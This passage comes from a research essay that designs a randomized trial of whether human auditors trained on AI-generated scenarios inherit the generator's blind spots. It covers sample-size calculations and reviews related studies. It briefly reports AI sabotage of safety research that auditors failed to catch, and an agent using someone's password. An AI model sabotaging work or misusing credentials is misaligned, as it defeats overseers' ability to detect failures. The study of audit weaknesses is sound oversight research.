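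To find out whether practising on a model's scenarios passes on its blind spots, researchers could test a large number of auditors and then randomly assign each to one of four groups. One group would practise on scenarios from the audited model, one on scenarios from an unrelated model, and one on scenarios people wrote from incident records. The fourth would get no practice. The three practice groups should spend the same time on the same number of cases. Everyone would then take a second test with new transcripts, because seeing the same questions twice can raise scores by itself, as may have happened in Stringham and colleagues' study.

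The test needs three sets of failures. The first contains kinds that the generator readily produces. The second contains kinds it did not produce, which researchers can identify by asking it for several hundred scenarios and comparing them with a list from incident records. For example, the medical image generator in *Assessing realism of artificial intelligence-generated colorectal polyp images* mostly produced common shapes of polyp (a growth in the bowel) and could not reliably produce rare types such as lateral spreading tumours. Real photographs of those tumours would make a good second set for doctors who had trained on its images.

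The third set contains independently confirmed natural failures. *And Artificial Intelligence Created the Polyps…*, an editorial on that study, proposes a trial in which doctors train on synthetic images and researchers check their diagnoses against histology, the examination of tissue under a microscope. Histology does not depend on what the image looks like or what the generator learned. For an AI agent, the equivalent of histology might be server logs or a statement from the person whose password the agent used.

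The first two sets should differ only in the kind of failure. If a model writes the first and people write the second, auditors may do worse on the second because the style is unfamiliar. Each set also needs transcripts without failures, so that researchers can tell a change in auditors' ability to detect failures from a change in how readily they flag them. The people marking the answers should not know which group an auditor was in.

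The main results would come from comparing each practice group with the group that had no practice:

| Result | Failures the generator produces | Failures it did not produce | Natural failures | κ with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | More caught | Fewer caught | Depends on the mix of kinds | Rises |
| Mere lack of benefit | More caught, or no change | No change | Little or no gain beyond familiar kinds | May rise |
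| Safe transfer | More caught | More caught | More caught | Does not rise |

The second set shows most clearly whether practice has done harm. The natural failures show how much that harm matters, because a course can worsen performance on a rare kind of failure and still reduce joint misses overall. A small trial will often fail to detect a real fall in performance, so a statistically insignificant difference is not enough to establish that nothing changed. Researchers should decide beforehand how large a fall they would accept, and call the practice safe only if the confidence interval rules out a larger one.

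Comparing the practice groups would help locate the cause. The two generators will probably leave out different kinds of failure, so researchers can label each test case with the generators that missed it. If auditors do worse only on failures their own model left out, practice on that model's scenarios is very likely responsible. If both model-trained groups do worse than the incident group on the same failures, both models probably leave out those failures. If even the incident group does worse than auditors with no practice, the problem may be practicing on any limited set of cases, as at Three Mile Island.

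### How many auditors it would take

Suppose that auditors without practice catch 60 per cent of the failures in the second set, and researchers want to detect a fall to 50 per cent. The usual formula for the number of independent judgements in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates. The figure 1.96 sets the usual 5 per cent risk of a false positive, and 0.84 gives the trial 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The result is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 judgements per group.

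But judgements by the same person are not independent, because a careful auditor tends to do well on every case. If each auditor judges k cases and the correlation between her results is r, the number of judgements each group needs grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)r. With 20 cases per auditor and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 2.9. Each group then needs about 1,115 judgements, or 56 auditors, and the four groups need 224 auditors in total.

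| Fall in hit rate | Failures per auditor | Auditors per group | Judgements per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 50% | 10 | 74 | 740 |
| 60% to 50% | 20 | 56 | 1,120 |
| 60% to 50% | 40 | 48 | 1,920 |
| 60% to 53% | 20 | 114 | 2,280 |

Doubling the reading from 20 transcripts to 40 reduces the number of auditors needed per group by only eight, so recruiting more people and giving each less to read is more efficient. Detecting the seven-point fall in the last row takes about twice as many auditors. A fall of that size was enough to cancel the benefit of practice in the joint-miss example.

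These numbers are minimums. Testing three practice groups against the fourth creates three chances of a false positive, and a standard correction for this raises the number of auditors needed per group from 56 to 75. The calculation also covers only the second set. At an hour per transcript, 224 auditors would spend 4,480 hours on that set before reading any clean transcripts. The formula doesn't account for unusual test cases either. If everyone reads the same 20 transcripts, two or three unusual ones could distort the result, so it is better to draw each auditor's 20 from a pool of perhaps 200.

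Recruitment would be difficult. Waikel and colleagues contacted 2,515 people and received 106 completed surveys on Kabuki syndrome and 102 on Noonan syndrome, which left between 22 and 31 people in each group. A single firm might manage ten auditors per group. With 20 failures per auditor, it could reliably detect only a fall of about 24 points or more. A fall that large would be worth knowing about, but a firm that found no significant difference could not conclude that its course was safe.

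### Failures that nobody has found

The second set can include only failures that the people who built the test knew about. No test can directly measure failures that both they and the generator missed, but there are partial answers.

Researchers can have auditors from all four groups record verdicts on a batch of real transcripts, then rescore those verdicts whenever someone finds a new failure in the batch. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January 2026, and staff found it in August. If auditors from different courses had read that transcript in the spring, researchers could have compared their verdicts in the autumn. This method is slow, and it favours failures that eventually cause visible damage. If the later search relies on a model from the same family, it may also miss the same failures.

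Another approach is to have experienced people re-audit a random sample of transcripts that everyone passed, with more time and with knowledge of recent incidents. If they read 300 and find nothing, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent contain a failure they would recognise. This helps with common failures, but not with one that occurs once in 120 million transcripts or one that the second readers would also consider normal.

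Outside testers, both ordinary users and specialists, can add failures that the generator and the test writers missed. If they write their cases before seeing the test, comparing those cases with the test also gives a minimum estimate of how much it leaves out.

Researchers can also create a gap on purpose by removing one known kind of failure from a random half of the practice sets, then testing all the trainees on it. This would show how an omission affects trainees, even if no one knows what the model actually omits. But failures that people can already describe may be easier to spot than unknown ones, so the experiment could understate the harm.

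### The nearest studies so far

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned auditors of AI to different sources of practice and then tested whether they had inherited a model's blind spots. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) told human auditors the true answer after each case, but overall the auditors did not distinguish sabotaged from honest research significantly better than chance.

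Park and colleagues gave 71 students, most of them new to red-teaming, 12 minutes with AI suggestions and 12 minutes without them to find faults in a shopping assistant. The suggestions came from the same family of models as the assistant, Gemini 2.5. With help, the students' average success rate per attempt rose from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent, and they tried 3.3 strategies on average instead of 2.5. But the number of failure types they looked for rose only from 2.4 to 2.6, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The model gave them new ways to look for much the same failures. About half of the students used the AI first and then worked alone, so comparing the two orders could show whether its ideas stayed with them, although 12 minutes is very little training.

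Medical studies come closer to comparing sources of practice. Waikel and colleagues gave all the doctors a written description of the condition. One group received nothing else, while the others also saw five real photographs, five generated faces, or five strips in which a generated face gradually changed from unaffected to affected. The table shows the share of affected faces that the doctors then recognised:

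| Teaching material | Kabuki syndrome | Noonan syndrome |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 48.5% | 65.3% |
| Text and real photographs | 60.3% | 74.3% |
| Text and generated faces | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| Text and generated strips | 59.6% | 71.0% |

Real photographs had the highest average for both conditions and were the only images that significantly improved recognition of Noonan syndrome. The generated images were not significantly worse than the real ones, but the groups were small and the test had been screened with Face2Gene.

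In *Generative adversarial networks synthetic optical coherence tomography images as an education tool* (2024), Peng, Xie and colleagues randomly assigned 40 medical students and eye doctors in training to learn from real or generated scans of the retina. A week later, both groups scored about 93 out of 100 on real scans. This is good evidence that generated cases can teach people to recognize the kinds of cases they cover. The lessons included only normal eyes and three kinds of abnormality, all of which the generator could produce, so the trial had no equivalent of the second test set.

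Another study suggests that people can do well where a model does badly. In *Using artificial intelligence to improve human performance* (2024), Tabuchi, Engelmann and Maeda used 600 synthetic images of one type to teach students to detect eye disease. The students' accuracy on that type rose from 43.6 to 74.1 per cent, about the same as a leading AI model's. On a different type of eye image, their accuracy rose from 42.7 to 68.7 per cent, while the AI model's was 40 per cent. But that model was a diagnostic system, and a different model had generated the practice images. The study also compared the same students before and after the course, without a control group.

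The final examination at Xiangya Hospital also used cases that had not appeared in practice, but Vicente and Matute's experiments with coloured cells come closest to directly testing whether blind spots are passed on, because they compared users and non-users of a biased system on the samples it got wrong. A first trial with auditors could make the same kind of comparison, using practice scenarios from different sources instead of the system's advice.
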